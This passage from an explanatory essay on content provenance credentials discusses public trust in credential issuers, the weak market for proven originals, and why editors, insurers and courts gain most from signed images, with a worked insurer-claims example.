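If people are becoming indifferent to what is real, credentials will change little, as Wihbey argues. The readers who didn't click in Forstner and colleagues' experiment may have been indifferent, or they may have assumed that photographs on a news site were real. If they assumed that, even those who cared a great deal would have had no reason to check.

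If people still care about authenticity but distrust the evidence, the value of a credential depends on whether they trust its issuer. They have to trust both the company that built the camera and the authority that certified it. Wihbey thinks provenance systems are only as credible as the institutions behind them, however sound the cryptography. There is some evidence that issuers can win over doubters. Trattner and colleagues cite an early BBC study in which credentials raised trust among people who did not use BBC News, though someone convinced that the BBC lies might react differently.

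Under the scarcity view, buyers would pay extra for proven originals, and that premium would pay for cameras, licences and staff. Evidence from songs, stories and games gives little reason to expect the general public to pay much. News agencies are more promising customers, because they can lose clients over a fake, as SalamPix did.

### Editors, courts and insurers

Professional users need proof that content is genuine even if the public does not care. A picture editor has to decide whether to print a photograph, and an insurer whether to pay for a dented car. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) predicts that credentials will be most valuable in newsrooms, election offices, courts and public agencies. The US Department of Defense's guidance, *Content Credentials*, also calls it a misconception that credentials matter only to photojournalism.

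These users can also avoid the start-up problem, because they can demand credentials from everyone who sends them pictures. Suppose an insurer requires customers to photograph damage with an app that signs each picture. Of 1,000 claims, 20 are forged, and the forgers can't get the app to sign their pictures. Another 1% of the 980 honest customers, about ten people, fail to use the app properly. Two thirds of the unsigned claims are then forged, so a missing signature is a good reason to investigate, even if few pictures elsewhere have credentials. It would still be wrong to refuse payment automatically, because the other third are honest.

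An editor who receives a stranger's video from a war zone can't impose such a rule, but can ask for the original file and examine its record in detail. Trained staff can also handle the uncertain results that confuse the public. Young and colleagues suggest showing ordinary viewers only high-confidence results and giving forensic investigators access to the rest.

Courts and insurers still have to decide what a genuine picture proves. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends that anyone making a consequential decision check the original records and confirm the claim through a separate channel. An accounts department that receives a screenshot of a payment should check the bank's own records, whether or not the image is signed. The insurer's signed photograph proves that the car has a dent, but the insurer would need a witness or a police report to learn who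 caused it.
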